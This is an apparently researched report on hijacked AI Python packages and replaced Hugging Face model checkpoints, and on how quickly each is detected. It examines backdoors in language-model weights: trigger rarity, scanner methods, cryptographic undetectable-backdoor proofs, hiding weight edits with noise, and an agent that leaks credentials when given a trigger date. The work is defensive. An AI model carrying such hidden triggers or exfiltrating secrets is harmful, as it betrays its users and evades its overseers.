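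Callum McMahon of FutureSearch reported the LiteLLM attack, according to the official advisory, which Schaumann (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. According to FutureSearch's timeline, the attacker uploaded version 1.82.8 at 10:52 UTC. Six minutes later, McMahon started a tool in the code editor Cursor, and the tool fetched the newest LiteLLM as a dependency. The malware then began creating new processes in an endless loop. At 11:09, 17 minutes after the upload, about 11,000 of them were running and he had to restart his laptop.

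The restart also interrupted the malware's attempt to install itself permanently, leaving only an empty file. McMahon asked the AI tool Claude Code to find out why the laptop had frozen. By the end of that conversation, they had analysed the malware and published a warning.

Another user, dot_treo, found the malware separately. In *Tell HN*, dot_treo described a laptop running out of memory during the setup of a new project. The user looked through the library and found a block of encoded text in the proxy server's code.

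The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks that without this mistake, the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer and done much more damage (InfoQ, 2026). Trend Micro makes a similar argument. The mistake certainly led to an earlier discovery by McMahon, who had not chosen to install LiteLLM and had no other reason to look at it.

But later cases suggest that somebody might have found the March malware within hours even if it hadn't crashed a laptop. People quickly noticed the telnyx, October LiteLLM and agent-framework releases, and the known accounts of those don't mention crashes. If Sonatype's scanner worked as the company describes, at least one organisation had also spotted the March malware before any laptop crashed. The later cases aren't fully comparable, because researchers were watching for more attacks after March and had just studied the methods of the group behind telnyx.

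Outsiders can find some hijacked releases by comparing the published files with the project's public code. Singh did this for LiteLLM 1.107.0 and found that its source archive on PyPI didn't match the code that LiteLLM had tagged as 1.107.0 on GitHub. The version number in the tagged code was 1.108.0. The archive matched a commit made almost two hours later, apart from five edited files. One edit was a single line in the build settings that copied the malicious files into the finished package.

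A computer could make that comparison within minutes of a release. However, the other four edits were harmless, and Singh found them in earlier clean releases too. A tool that flagged every mismatch would also have flagged those releases, and maintainers would soon have learned to ignore it.

### Eleven days inside LiteLLM

The October intruder was active in LiteLLM's systems from 10 October and went undetected for the eleven days before publishing the malicious release. LiteLLM noticed the release in under 80 minutes.

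The intruder's workflows for copying secrets left records, but the records looked like ordinary development work, and LiteLLM's staff were almost the only people who could have questioned them. Zanki published evidence of the workflows on 23 October, after the release had given people a reason to look for it.

A public release attracts much more scrutiny. Thousands of machines install it within minutes, and several companies scan it, hoping to be the first to announce an attack. LiteLLM also responded quickly once the attack was announced. By 20:30 UTC the same day, less than nine hours after the release went out, *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) described the incident as under control.

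The quick detection times measure how soon people noticed malicious releases, not how soon they noticed that publishing access had been stolen. An intruder who only wanted LiteLLM's own secrets could have taken them without publishing a package, and might never have been caught.

### Would people find a quiet hijack as quickly?

The table can only include hijacks that somebody discovered, so it doesn't show that people usually find hijacked AI libraries within hours. Most of the malware in it was also conspicuous. It mined cryptocurrency, crashed computers, or added large blocks of disguised code that didn't belong in the library, which is the kind of code scanners look for.

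A patient attacker could change a few lines of existing code so that a security check sometimes failed. The change would look like an ordinary bug, use no extra processor time, and contact no unfamiliar server. A reviewer who found it might fix it without suspecting an attack.

A quieter attack can go unnoticed for longer, as happened with the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that comes with most Linux systems. An attacker contributed to the project for about two years and became one of its maintainers, then put the backdoor into two releases in February and March 2024. PyPI notes that the malicious code was in a binary archive file, which was hard for people or software to review. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor on 29 March, 34 days after the first malicious release. He had been investigating why remote logins took about half a second longer than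 usual.

Unlike in the AI cases, the XZ Utils attacker had earned the right to publish instead of stealing it, and the releases had mostly reached test versions of Linux, so fewer people were using them. The attacker was careful but was still caught because the backdoor caused a delay as a side effect. A version without the delay could have gone unnoticed for longer.

Broader studies found much longer exposure. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) examined malicious packages published between November 2015 and November 2019 and found that they were available for an average of 209 days before being publicly reported. The median was 67 days, so a minority of very long cases raised the average. The longest case, at 1,216 days, was an npm package that an attacker took over after its owner abandoned it.

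These figures predate PyPI's current reporting system and mix hijacks with fake packages that few people installed. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) reports that, as of August 2019, none of the three registries it studied claimed to analyse or review uploads routinely. Scanning is far more extensive today than it was then.

That study also found that popular malicious packages tended to last fewer days, possibly because more users gave more chances for someone to notice them. The AI cases fit this pattern well, as does a much slower discovery on PyPI. According to *CHASE* (2026), a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials survived there from March 2021 to November 2024. It had 37,100 downloads, or fewer than 30 a day. The malicious LiteLLM versions reached 37,100 downloads in about 47 minutes at their average rate in March.

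Popularity doesn't speed up detection much if the malware causes no problems that users would notice. A quiet change to LiteLLM would reach more people than one to an obscure package, but the library would appear to work normally for all of them.

Recent records are also biased towards quick discoveries, because the slow ones haven't happened yet. For example, a hijack published after 10 May 2026 that took 209 days to find, the average in the 2020 study, would still be missing from the record on 5 December.

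The evidence suggests that conspicuous malware in a popular AI library will probably be noticed within hours, but it gives no reliable estimate for subtle changes. Investigators can look for old subtle changes because nobody can replace a file on PyPI after publication, but they have to compare the files with their source and recognise which differences are malicious.

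## How quickly would a replaced checkpoint be noticed?

To detect a replaced checkpoint, someone has to notice that the files have changed and then work out that the change is harmful. With the hijacked libraries, the second step was often quick, because an investigator who opened the package could read the malicious code. Weights are only numbers and can't be read this way, so a publisher might spot an unexpected commit within minutes and still have no way to tell what the new weights do.

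### Who would see that the files had changed?

Anyone can look up the new commit and compare the file's hash with the old one, but few people have a reason to. Hugging Face's ordinary notifications cover discussions and pull requests, so a publisher or user who wants to hear about every direct commit has to set up a webhook, which automatically messages another program whenever the repository changes. Programs that follow the `main` branch download the new files.

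Legitimate publishers also change their files often. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) reports over 2.5 million commits in 380,000 model repositories, or six to seven per model. These include 137,669 edits to `pytorch_model.bin`, a common name for a weights file. That count probably includes first uploads, because the paper also reports 381,570 edits, about one per model, to a housekeeping file that normally arrives with a repository's first commit. It therefore doesn't show how often publishers replace weights that people already use.

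Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) examined 52,227 language models in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*. Changes to weights files made up 40.87% of all file changes, and about a third of the models had at least one. The researchers report an average of 12 per model, although their own totals give about 31. A large model's weights are split across several files, so one update may count as several changes. By their count, only 0.66% of the changes came with a version number in the model's name.

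*Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that most repositories see few commits, while one had 97,237. It attributes the extreme cases mostly to automated jobs, such as those that upload a model after every training step. A malicious commit would be very hard to spot in such a repository, but much more conspicuous in one holding a finished model that nobody had touched for a year. The paper also found that about 40% of commits made more than a week after the previous one involved documentation, so a late commit that changes only the weights might be worth an alert.

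An attacker would have plenty of vague commit messages to copy. Castaño and colleagues list real examples, including "Upload folder using huggingface_hub" and "Safetensor added. Use this."

Outsiders usually can't check a model against its source the way they can check a Python package. Retraining a large model to check it is expensive, and Ajibode and colleagues found information about the training data in only 15.6% of the repositories they studied. So it is mostly up to the publisher to recognise an unauthorised change.

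### What the hub's scanners check

Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on uploaded files. For pickle files, it also extracts the list of functions the file would import, according to Zhao and colleagues. Outside companies, including Protect AI, also scan the hub. Nguyen and colleagues report that Protect AI's database held 4 million scans of 1.4 million repositories by April 2025.

Zhao and colleagues explain that these tools mainly search for particular libraries and function calls and don't analyse what the code does. This can cause false alarms, as it did with the Ultralytics models, and can also let malware through. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which disguised malicious pickle files got past PickleScan, a widely used import checker, but they don't give a miss rate.

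Zhao and colleagues built a more thorough scanner that extracts the code and traces how data moves through it to dangerous functions. Besides the 91 malicious models, it found nine malicious loading scripts among 176,000 datasets. Nobody knows how many malicious files it missed, because there is no complete list of those on the hub.

Better code analysis would still not detect altered weights, which contain no code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning for code hidden in model files and treats behaviour hidden in the weights as a separate problem.

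### Why ordinary tests can miss a trigger

Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction *p* of ordinary prompts, and a tester tries *n* prompts chosen at random. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million and the tester tries 10,000 prompts, the chance of hitting it at least once is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. The tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance. Even then, a person or program would have to recognise the bad answer among the 3 million.

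Users might enter the trigger sooner. A model that answers a million prompts a day would receive it about once a day. But the user who got the strange answer would probably take it for an ordinary mistake, since language models make many of them.

The calculation also makes detection look easier than it is, because it assumes that the trigger occurs in ordinary text. An attacker can choose a string of characters that nobody would type by accident. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a model for deciding on loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on past applications and finds nothing wrong, but the supplier can get any loan approved by slightly altering the application, for instance by changing the last digits of the amount requested.

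*SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out credentials if its instructions give the current year as 2026. Millions of test prompts dated 2025 would not reveal this behavior, so a larger test doesn't help unless it includes the trigger date. The agent's visible reply is also the same with and without the trigger, so a tester would have to inspect its actions as well as its text.

### Reflection 70B: a mismatch that people found within days

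Ordinary tests are much better at finding general damage to a model than targeted changes. The release of Reflection 70B in September 2024 shows how quickly tests can reveal such damage, although it involved no known hijack.

Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open model and described it as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had learned to check its own answers. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) dates the announcement to Friday 6 September, but its *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* gives 5 September.

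On 7 September, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that the published weights scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and significantly below Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer replied the same day that something had gone wrong during the upload to Hugging Face.

By the evening of 8 September, users were citing a comparison on GitHub that suggested the model derived from Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1. Artificial Analysis had tested a private version on HyperWrite's service. It performed better than the published weights but not as well as the company had claimed, and the testers couldn't verify which model they had been using. VentureBeat reports that Shumer apologised on 10 September without providing corrected weights. The founder of the company that had supplied training data said he had not managed to reproduce the original scores.

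Outsiders therefore took one or two days to find that the files didn't match the claims, and at most about a day more to compare the weights with those of other models. Five days after the announcement, people were still arguing about whether the cause was an upload error, a faulty evaluation or fraud. A hijacker could benefit from the same confusion, because an upload error is a believable explanation for a damaged checkpoint.

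The conditions were unusually good for quick discovery. Shumer had published specific scores and made a bold claim, so many people wanted to test the model that weekend. An established model gets far less attention. A company might test one when it first adopts it and not again until it plans an update. Poor results might not alarm the company either, since the users Jiang and colleagues interviewed described gaps between claimed and actual performance as a common problem.

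### Searching the weights for a backdoor

A tester who has the weights can do more than try prompts. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that searches for an unknown trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorise the examples used to train the backdoor, and can be made to repeat them. The scanner uses this as follows:

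1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. The output often includes complete poisoned examples, with the trigger.
2. It collects pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction.
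4. It ranks the pieces by how much they behave like triggers.

Three signs distinguish a trigger. The model's output changes sharply when the trigger is present. The output also becomes more predictable, especially if the backdoor always produces the same sentence. The third sign appears in the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the processing of later ones. A trigger's words strongly influence each other but have little effect on how the model processes the rest of the prompt.

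The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single piece of the five-piece trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Backdoors in other models were harder to activate with fragments.

According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test on six models whose trigger made them write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger for most of them. All the models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

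Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Zero errors in 13 tests is consistent with a true rate as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would produce about 33,000 false alarms across the 3.27 million public model repositories that Malspark scanned in November.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and lists several kinds of backdoor that it may miss. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had trained the backdoor into the model with poisoned examples. Someone with a hijacked account could instead edit the weights directly, as in the rank-one edits described earlier. The model would then have no poisoned examples to repeat, so the scanner would probably fail at the first step, although nobody appears to have published a test of this.

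Other methods have different weaknesses:

- **Searching for the general subject of a trigger.** *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" switched to hostile output. The method's top suggestions included "you are now deployed". None of the suggestions activated the backdoor, but they would have told an investigator where to look.
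- **Starting from the bad behaviour.** Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed that the investigator already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy examples and failed in more realistic settings.
- **Watching the model's replies.** *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms from comparing a model's answers with normal ones. The evaluation covered one backdoored model.
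- **Watching the model's internal activity.** According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple classifiers have separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly in laboratory models. They can raise an alarm only once the trigger has appeared.

These methods examine a suspect model by itself. After a replacement, defenders would often have the previous version too, and could do better by subtracting its weights from the new ones. A rank-one edit would change only one weight matrix, and the difference there would be exactly α u vᵀ. Full retraining changes weights throughout the model, so an edit this small would look suspicious at once. The attacker could hide it by retraining the whole model or adding a little random noise to all the weights.

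### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Their two main results make different assumptions about what the investigator can see.

The first applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The investigator can submit inputs and see the answers, but can't look at the weights. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If part of the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. To find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, the investigator would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can do. Even extensive testing of the model's behaviour will therefore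 not reveal the backdoor.

People who download a checkpoint can also inspect its weights, and the first construction makes no attempt to hide the signature check from them. The second result covers this case, but only for certain simple networks. One type computes:

**h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )**

Here *x* is the input, the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random, and training sets only the weights *wᵢ*. The attacker instead chooses the *gᵢ* so that adding a secret key *k* to the input shifts each product *gᵢ·x* by about one half, ignoring whole numbers. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the model's answer. Anyone without the key would have to solve a problem about lattices to tell the chosen numbers from random ones. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the same problem underlies much of modern cryptography.

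This result is much narrower than the phrase "undetectable backdoors" suggests, because it covers only networks with one hidden layer, not language models, and requires the attacker to control the random numbers used in training. Anyone who obtains a triggered input and the original can recover the key by subtracting the original from the triggered input.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues extended the idea to pretrained image classifiers with many layers. Their attack adds a faint signal to some of the weights and covers it with random noise. They proved that distinguishing the backdoored model from one with only the noise added is at least as hard as *sparse PCA*, a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient program can solve at the settings the attack uses.

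In tests on a standard set of small images, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing across all the tests. But the altered models lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, and a publisher who repeated the original tests would probably notice a loss near the top of that range.

The proof matters less if someone kept the original file. They could compare it with the new file and see that somebody had added noise, even if they couldn't tell whether the noise concealed a backdoor. If the publisher hadn't authorised any change, the added noise would be reason enough to withdraw the new file.

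For language models, Choudhary and colleagues cite a construction based on program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell how it works. They consider the construction impractical for now.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) identifies a limit on what attackers can achieve by poisoning. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can run the same training and learn to recognise it too, using no more labelled examples than the attacker did. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whenever the attacker's rule was too hard for the defender to learn, the model couldn't learn it either.

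This offers little protection against a hijacked account. An intruder with a write token can edit the weights directly, a case Kaneko excludes. The defender also needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and may have none shortly after the checkpoint is replaced.

### Estimates for three kinds of change

| What the attacker changed | Time until someone recognises the problem | Basis |
|---|---|---|
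| Added undisguised malicious code or instructions | Hours to a few days | Observed for attackers' own repositories; inferred for a genuine model |
| Damaged the model's general performance | One to three days for a new, heavily tested model; perhaps weeks for an established one | Observed once for a new model (Reflection 70B); inferred for an established one |
| Added a rare trigger to the weights | Months or longer, and possibly never | Inferred; no known case |

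The estimate for malicious code rests on two cases from November 2026. Hugging Face disabled the fake Llama model within a day and Mir2k's altered chat templates within about three days. As with libraries, cases that take longer to notice may still be undiscovered. A genuine publisher's reputation might also delay suspicion.

An established model could stay damaged for weeks before anyone worked out why, because its users would first suspect their own software or data. Users would find severe damage sooner. If a popular chat model started producing nonsense, they would probably complain within hours of the first new downloads.

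The estimate for triggered behaviour is the least certain. Current scanners might find a backdoor that responds to a fixed phrase with a fixed answer, if somebody ran them on the new files. A backdoor triggered by a date or a subject, or made by carefully editing the weights, would be harder to find and might not be noticed until it caused damage.

All three estimates apply only if the publisher misses the commit. A publisher who receives an alert for every change to the weights could reverse an unfamiliar one the same day, without finding out what the new weights were meant to do.

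## Which safeguards would have stopped these attacks?

A user who refused every PyPI release younger than three days would have avoided all the hijacked versions of Ultralytics, LiteLLM, telnyx, PyTorch Lightning and agent-framework, because each was available for less than 13 hours. No single fix would have protected every publisher, because attackers got in by different routes. LiteLLM had already adopted Trusted Publishing when its own pipeline released malware in October 2026. Model users can protect themselves best by pinning a commit. Waiting helps them less, because altered weights might go unnoticed for months.

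### Publishing without a stored token

With Trusted Publishing, PyPI checks the identity of a workflow each time it wants to publish. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023), from the security company that helped build the feature, explains how it uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service vouch for an identity to another. For a project on GitHub, the steps are:

1. The project's owner logs in to PyPI once and enters the GitHub account, the repository and the workflow file that may publish.
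2. When the workflow runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token, a short statement of which repository, workflow file and branch the job belongs to. GitHub signs the statement.
3. The workflow sends the identity token to PyPI.
4. PyPI checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the owner's entries.
5. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that expires after 15 minutes.

The owner enters only public information, so a thief who reads these settings gains nothing. But a typing mistake could authorise the wrong repository or workflow, which GitHub warns is equivalent to sharing an API token with it.

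PyPI checks only where a publishing request comes from. Posit's *Trusted publishing*, the manual for a similar feature on a platform for sharing data applications, warns that anyone who can push to the authorised repository or run its pipeline can publish. LiteLLM's attacker published this way in October.

If a project gives up its GitHub account name and a stranger registers it, a check based on names alone could accept the stranger's workflow. Posit reports that repositories created on GitHub since 15 July 2026 use permanent identifiers in their identity tokens by default, and that older repositories can opt in.

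More than 50,000 projects were using Trusted Publishing by the end of 2025, according to PyPI (2025), and over 20% of that year's file uploads came through it. Its share of uploads rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% by October 2025, according to a talk description from Open Source Summit North America (2026).

Total uploads also grew between those months, from 241,000 new files in February 2024 to 377,000 in October 2025 (PyPI, 2025). Trusted Publishing was spreading quickly, but together the figures imply that uploads using stored tokens still rose from about 217,000 a month to roughly 280,000.

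### Deleting the tokens that remain

Trusted Publishing fully protects a project against stolen upload tokens only if the project deletes those tokens, because PyPI accepts both methods for the same project. Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing, but its attacker still uploaded two versions with an old token. After the March hijack of LiteLLM, the Python Developer Tooling Handbook argued that nobody could have uploaded packages with a stolen token if LiteLLM had used Trusted Publishing, which is too strong a claim given what happened to Ultralytics.

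After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI's developers began discussing whether to revoke forgotten tokens automatically. Gooding reports that they considered revoking a token if its project had recently used Trusted Publishing and nobody had used the token for a set time. They were cautious because some build services don't support Trusted Publishing. The Ultralytics token would probably have met both conditions, since the project normally published through its workflow.

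In the March attack on LiteLLM, Trusted Publishing with no leftover token would have blocked the direct upload regardless of how the attacker got the token, which nobody has publicly established. The hijack might still have happened, because the attacker also controlled chief executive Krrish Dholakia's GitHub account and could perhaps have used it to start an official release instead.

The October attack depended on a key that LiteLLM had marked for revocation in May and then forgotten. Revoking it would have taken almost no effort and blocked the attacker's way in. Short-lived credentials are safer partly because they expire even if nobody remembers to revoke them.

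As far as anyone knows, none of these attacks started with a fake login page, so a phishing-resistant second factor would not have stopped them. It does protect against the kind of phishing that led to the `num2words` hijack. PyPI reports that more than 52% of its active users had such a second factor by the end of 2025.

### Keeping secrets out of the wrong jobs

PyPI advises maintainers not to use shared caches when they build releases. A build that downloads everything again is slower, but it can't reuse a file that an attacker has planted in the cache. This would have stopped the compromised Ultralytics releases 8.3.41 and 8.3.42.

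In the second phase of the Ultralytics attack, the attacker probably used an old PyPI token that had leaked from one of the project's workflows. That workflow only formatted incoming code and did not need to publish anything. If Ultralytics had kept the token out of it, the second phase would probably have failed.

Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, points out that LiteLLM made a similar mistake with the Trivy scanner. A scanner that runs in its own job, without secrets, can't leak a publishing token even if an attacker has replaced the scanner.

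Pinning the Trivy scanner is a weaker protection. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply* attributes the compromise to LiteLLM's unpinned copy of Trivy, but the builds that Boost Security sampled had fetched a clean version. Pinning would have helped only if another LiteLLM job had fetched the malicious version from a different source.

Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists fixed tags for released container images among the changes LiteLLM made after March. Fixed tags prevent anyone from replacing an image after publication, but they did not help in October, when the attacker published a new version with a new tag.

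Using fewer packages also helps. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the AI company Mistral's Python library, in a campaign that also hit more than 170 npm packages. LiteLLM connects its users to Mistral's models without installing that library, because it sends the requests itself. LiteLLM says the malware therefore never ran in its systems.

### Approval that an intruder can't give

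GitHub lets a project put its release job in an *environment*, a named set of rules that the job must satisfy before it runs. For example, a rule can require a chosen person to approve the job. PyPI recommends this, and a project can set its Trusted Publisher to accept only requests from that environment.

The project has to enter the environment's name on both GitHub and PyPI. If it leaves the field on PyPI empty, someone who edits the workflow can remove the environment and still publish. While investigating the Ultralytics attack, PyPI's staff noticed that maintainers could easily miss this requirement, and they considered adding a warning. They also found that leaving the field empty had made no difference to that attack.

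If Ultralytics had required its founder, Glenn Jocher, to approve every release, he would have had no reason to approve 8.3.41, which the bot account started without his knowledge. But he would have approved 8.3.42, because he started that release himself and believed it was the fix.

LiteLLM's device-bound approval was stricter, but the attacker had an owner's token and could have removed the rule.

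npm has moved the approval out of GitHub. With *staged publishing*, a workflow uploads a new version, but users can't install it until a maintainer approves it on npm with a second factor. Since 3 September 2026, new trusted publishers can only stage releases unless the maintainer also allows direct publishing, according to npm. Older configurations keep their previous behaviour.

If PyPI had required the same approval in October, LiteLLM's attacker would have needed a maintainer's PyPI login as well as the GitHub tokens. They might have found one in the 11 days they had to search the company's systems, but switching off GitHub's protections would no longer have been enough.

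An organisation can also limit what an intruder gains from one stolen token. Jensen and Wang report that LiteLLM's attacker used the owner's token from the agent platform to switch off the restrictions on the release repository. A token limited to the few repositories the agent worked on would not have allowed this.

Having fewer owners means fewer accounts can remove every other protection. This alone would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack, because the attacker needed only one owner's token. Owners also need a separate account for everyday work, so that the tokens on their laptops and in their tools don't carry an owner's rights.

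An alert for any new workflow that reads secrets would also have flagged the workflows Zanki found. If someone had investigated the alert, LiteLLM would have had 11 days to act.

### What an attestation proves

An attestation is useful only to someone who knows what to compare it with. The workflow creates one as follows:

1. It generates a temporary signing key.
2. It sends an identity token to Sigstore, the signing system that PyPI uses. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that connects the key to the repository, workflow file and commit.
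3. The workflow signs a statement containing the package file's name and hash.
4. Sigstore records the signature in its public log, and the workflow discards the key.
5. PyPI checks that the attestation matches the project's Trusted Publisher, then publishes it with the file.

To verify a file, a user calculates its hash, checks the signature and certificate, and reads which workflow made it. This confirms that the workflow handled that exact file, but not that the code is safe.

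According to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), attestations improve on PGP signatures, an older method that PyPI had already disabled. PGP required maintainers to create and protect their own keys, and users often had no reliable way to find out whose key had signed a package. Maintainers who use attestations have no lasting key to manage. According to Sigstore, projects produce attestations by default if they use Trusted Publishing and the official GitHub publishing step.

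A check for missing attestations would have caught the second phase of the Ultralytics attack. The project's workflow normally supplied attestations, but versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had none. An installer that kept a record of attestations on earlier releases could have rejected these two or prompted the user to investigate.

LiteLLM had no history of attestations in March because it published with a stored token. Brett Cannon, one of Python's core developers, argued in a post copied by Elektrine (2026) that attestations and `pylock.toml`, Python's standard lock-file format, would have helped against that attack. The format has a field for the identity of the workflow that published each package, so a tool updating the file could detect when the identity changes or disappears. This would have helped if LiteLLM had already been publishing attestations and its users had been using tools that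 compare them, but neither practice was common at the time.

After March, LiteLLM added signed build records, called attestations, so that users could verify its releases. But the company has said that its own pipeline signed October's malicious version, 1.107.0. That version therefore very probably had a valid attestation naming the correct repository and workflow, and a user who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

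*Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026), a talk at the EuroPython conference that July, had raised this problem by asking whether users could trust the green checkmark that registries show for releases made through Trusted Publishing. By then, npm, the Rust registry crates.io and RubyGems had also adopted the system. The checkmark is good evidence that a release was not uploaded with a stolen token, but it does not indicate whether an intruder controlled the pipeline.

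Comparing the package with its public source code is a separate check, and Singh showed that it exposed 1.107.0.

Neither pip nor uv, a newer installer, appears to check attestations by default. When PyPI launched attestations, it announced an interface that installers could use to check them and reported that more than 20,000 had already been published (PyPI, 2024). But after the March hijacks, PyPI advised users to turn on cooldowns and use lock files, which both installers support.

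An installer could warn the user when a project that has always supplied attestations stops doing so. Rejecting every package without an attestation would be impractical, because on PyPI only uploads through Trusted Publishing can have one, and those made up only about a fifth of uploads in 2025.

### Lock files

An installer that uses a lock file downloads only the versions listed in it and stops if a file's hash doesn't match the recorded one. PyPI recommends `uv lock`, `pip-compile` with its hash option, or `pipenv` for creating lock files. In spring 2026, pip's own command for creating them was still in testing.

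Pinning package versions provided most of the protection against these attacks. People with a lock file were safe because it listed an older version. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook points out that a hash check alone would not have caught the March release, because the malicious files were genuine PyPI uploads with correct hashes.

According to LiteLLM, people who ran its official container image were not affected by the March attack because the image was built from pinned dependencies. In October, the attacker also published malicious container images, so users of the `latest` tag would have needed to pin the image's digest instead.

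A lock file stops protecting its users when someone updates it. If a developer had updated one during the 152 minutes when the March versions were available, the file could have recorded the malware's version and hash. Every machine that used the file would have installed the malware until PyPI blocked it and installations failed. A cooldown protects against this if the developer also applies it when updating the lock file.

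### Cooldowns

A cooldown makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age. In uv, setting `exclude-newer` to three days selects the newest version that was available three days ago. The equivalent setting in pip is `uploaded-prior-to`. pip 26.0 accepted only a fixed date, but PyPI expected pip 26.1, due in April 2026, to accept an age in days.

Both settings rely on the upload time recorded by the registry, which a hijacker can't choose. They also apply to dependencies the user has never heard of. PyPI recommends setting a cooldown once for the whole computer, so it protects every later installation. A computer-wide cooldown would have protected a developer whose code editor installed LiteLLM in the background, as happened in March.

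Waiting one day before installing a new release would have avoided every AI library hijack listed earlier. PyPI uses three days in its examples, and the Python Developer Tooling Handbook suggests seven for a company's internal mirror. A longer wait helps with attacks that are discovered more slowly, but seven days would not have been enough for the XZ Utils backdoor, which took 34 days to find.

PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs in March fetched the latest version, which suggests that few of those installs used a cooldown. Nobody appears to have measured how many people have turned one on since.

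### Do cooldowns delay security fixes?

If a new release fixes a serious flaw, users who wait three days to install it stay vulnerable during that time. LiteLLM (2026) argues that this delay has become more dangerous because attackers can use an AI agent to work out from a public fix how to exploit the flaw. In response, the company announced a private registry that provides fixes for the most severe flaws before the fixes are released publicly.

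PyPI agrees that a cooldown needs exceptions. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used programs that propose updates, don't apply cooldowns to security updates by default. A user can also turn off the cooldown for a single installation, which is reasonable when a trustworthy warning lists the fixed version.

These exceptions give a hijacker a narrow opening. Calling a malicious release a security fix in its release notes would not normally be enough, because update programs rely on public databases of known flaws. An honest mistake by the maintainers could be worse. Ultralytics, for example, released version 8.3.42 as a fix, but it contained the same miner.

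LiteLLM's private registry involves a similar trade-off. Its users receive urgent fixes sooner, but outside researchers cannot inspect those files first. If an intruder took over the registry, people might take longer to notice.

A short cooldown, with exceptions for releases that fix known flaws, seems sensible for most users. Most new releases don't fix an urgent flaw, so waiting a few days usually does little harm. The choice is harder for a program like LiteLLM's proxy, which holds valuable keys and may be reachable from the internet. Its operators need both a cooldown and someone who reads security warnings every day.

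### Who finds the malware if everyone waits?

A cooldown works because someone else examines the release first. Critics can reasonably object that this leaves the risk with people who install immediately, and that if everyone waited, nobody would report a malicious release.

The early cases support the objection to waiting before installing new releases. The first malicious Ultralytics version was discovered after it got a user's Colab account blocked, and the March LiteLLM release after it froze a user's laptop. If every user had waited three days to install them, the same problems might have appeared three days later on many computers at once.

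A cooldown doesn't require anyone to be infected first. Security companies scan new releases without waiting for users, as Sonatype says it did in March, and PyPI describes the purpose of a cooldown as giving researchers and administrators time to respond.

The reply is convincing for malware that scanners can recognise, but weaker for a subtle change that someone would notice only while using the library. An attacker could also program malware to stay inactive for a week. Early users, and outsiders watching for crashes or strange network traffic, would then see nothing unusual during that week, though a scanner that reads the code could still find the malware.

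### Pinning a model

A model pinned to a commit stays the same when an attacker changes `main`. If the publisher deletes that commit, the download fails, which is inconvenient but safe.

Pinning the model may not pin all of its code. Some model repositories refer to custom code in another repository, and Transformers has a separate option, `code_revision`, to pin that code's version. A user who turns on `trust_remote_code` and pins only the model could still run changed code from the other repository.

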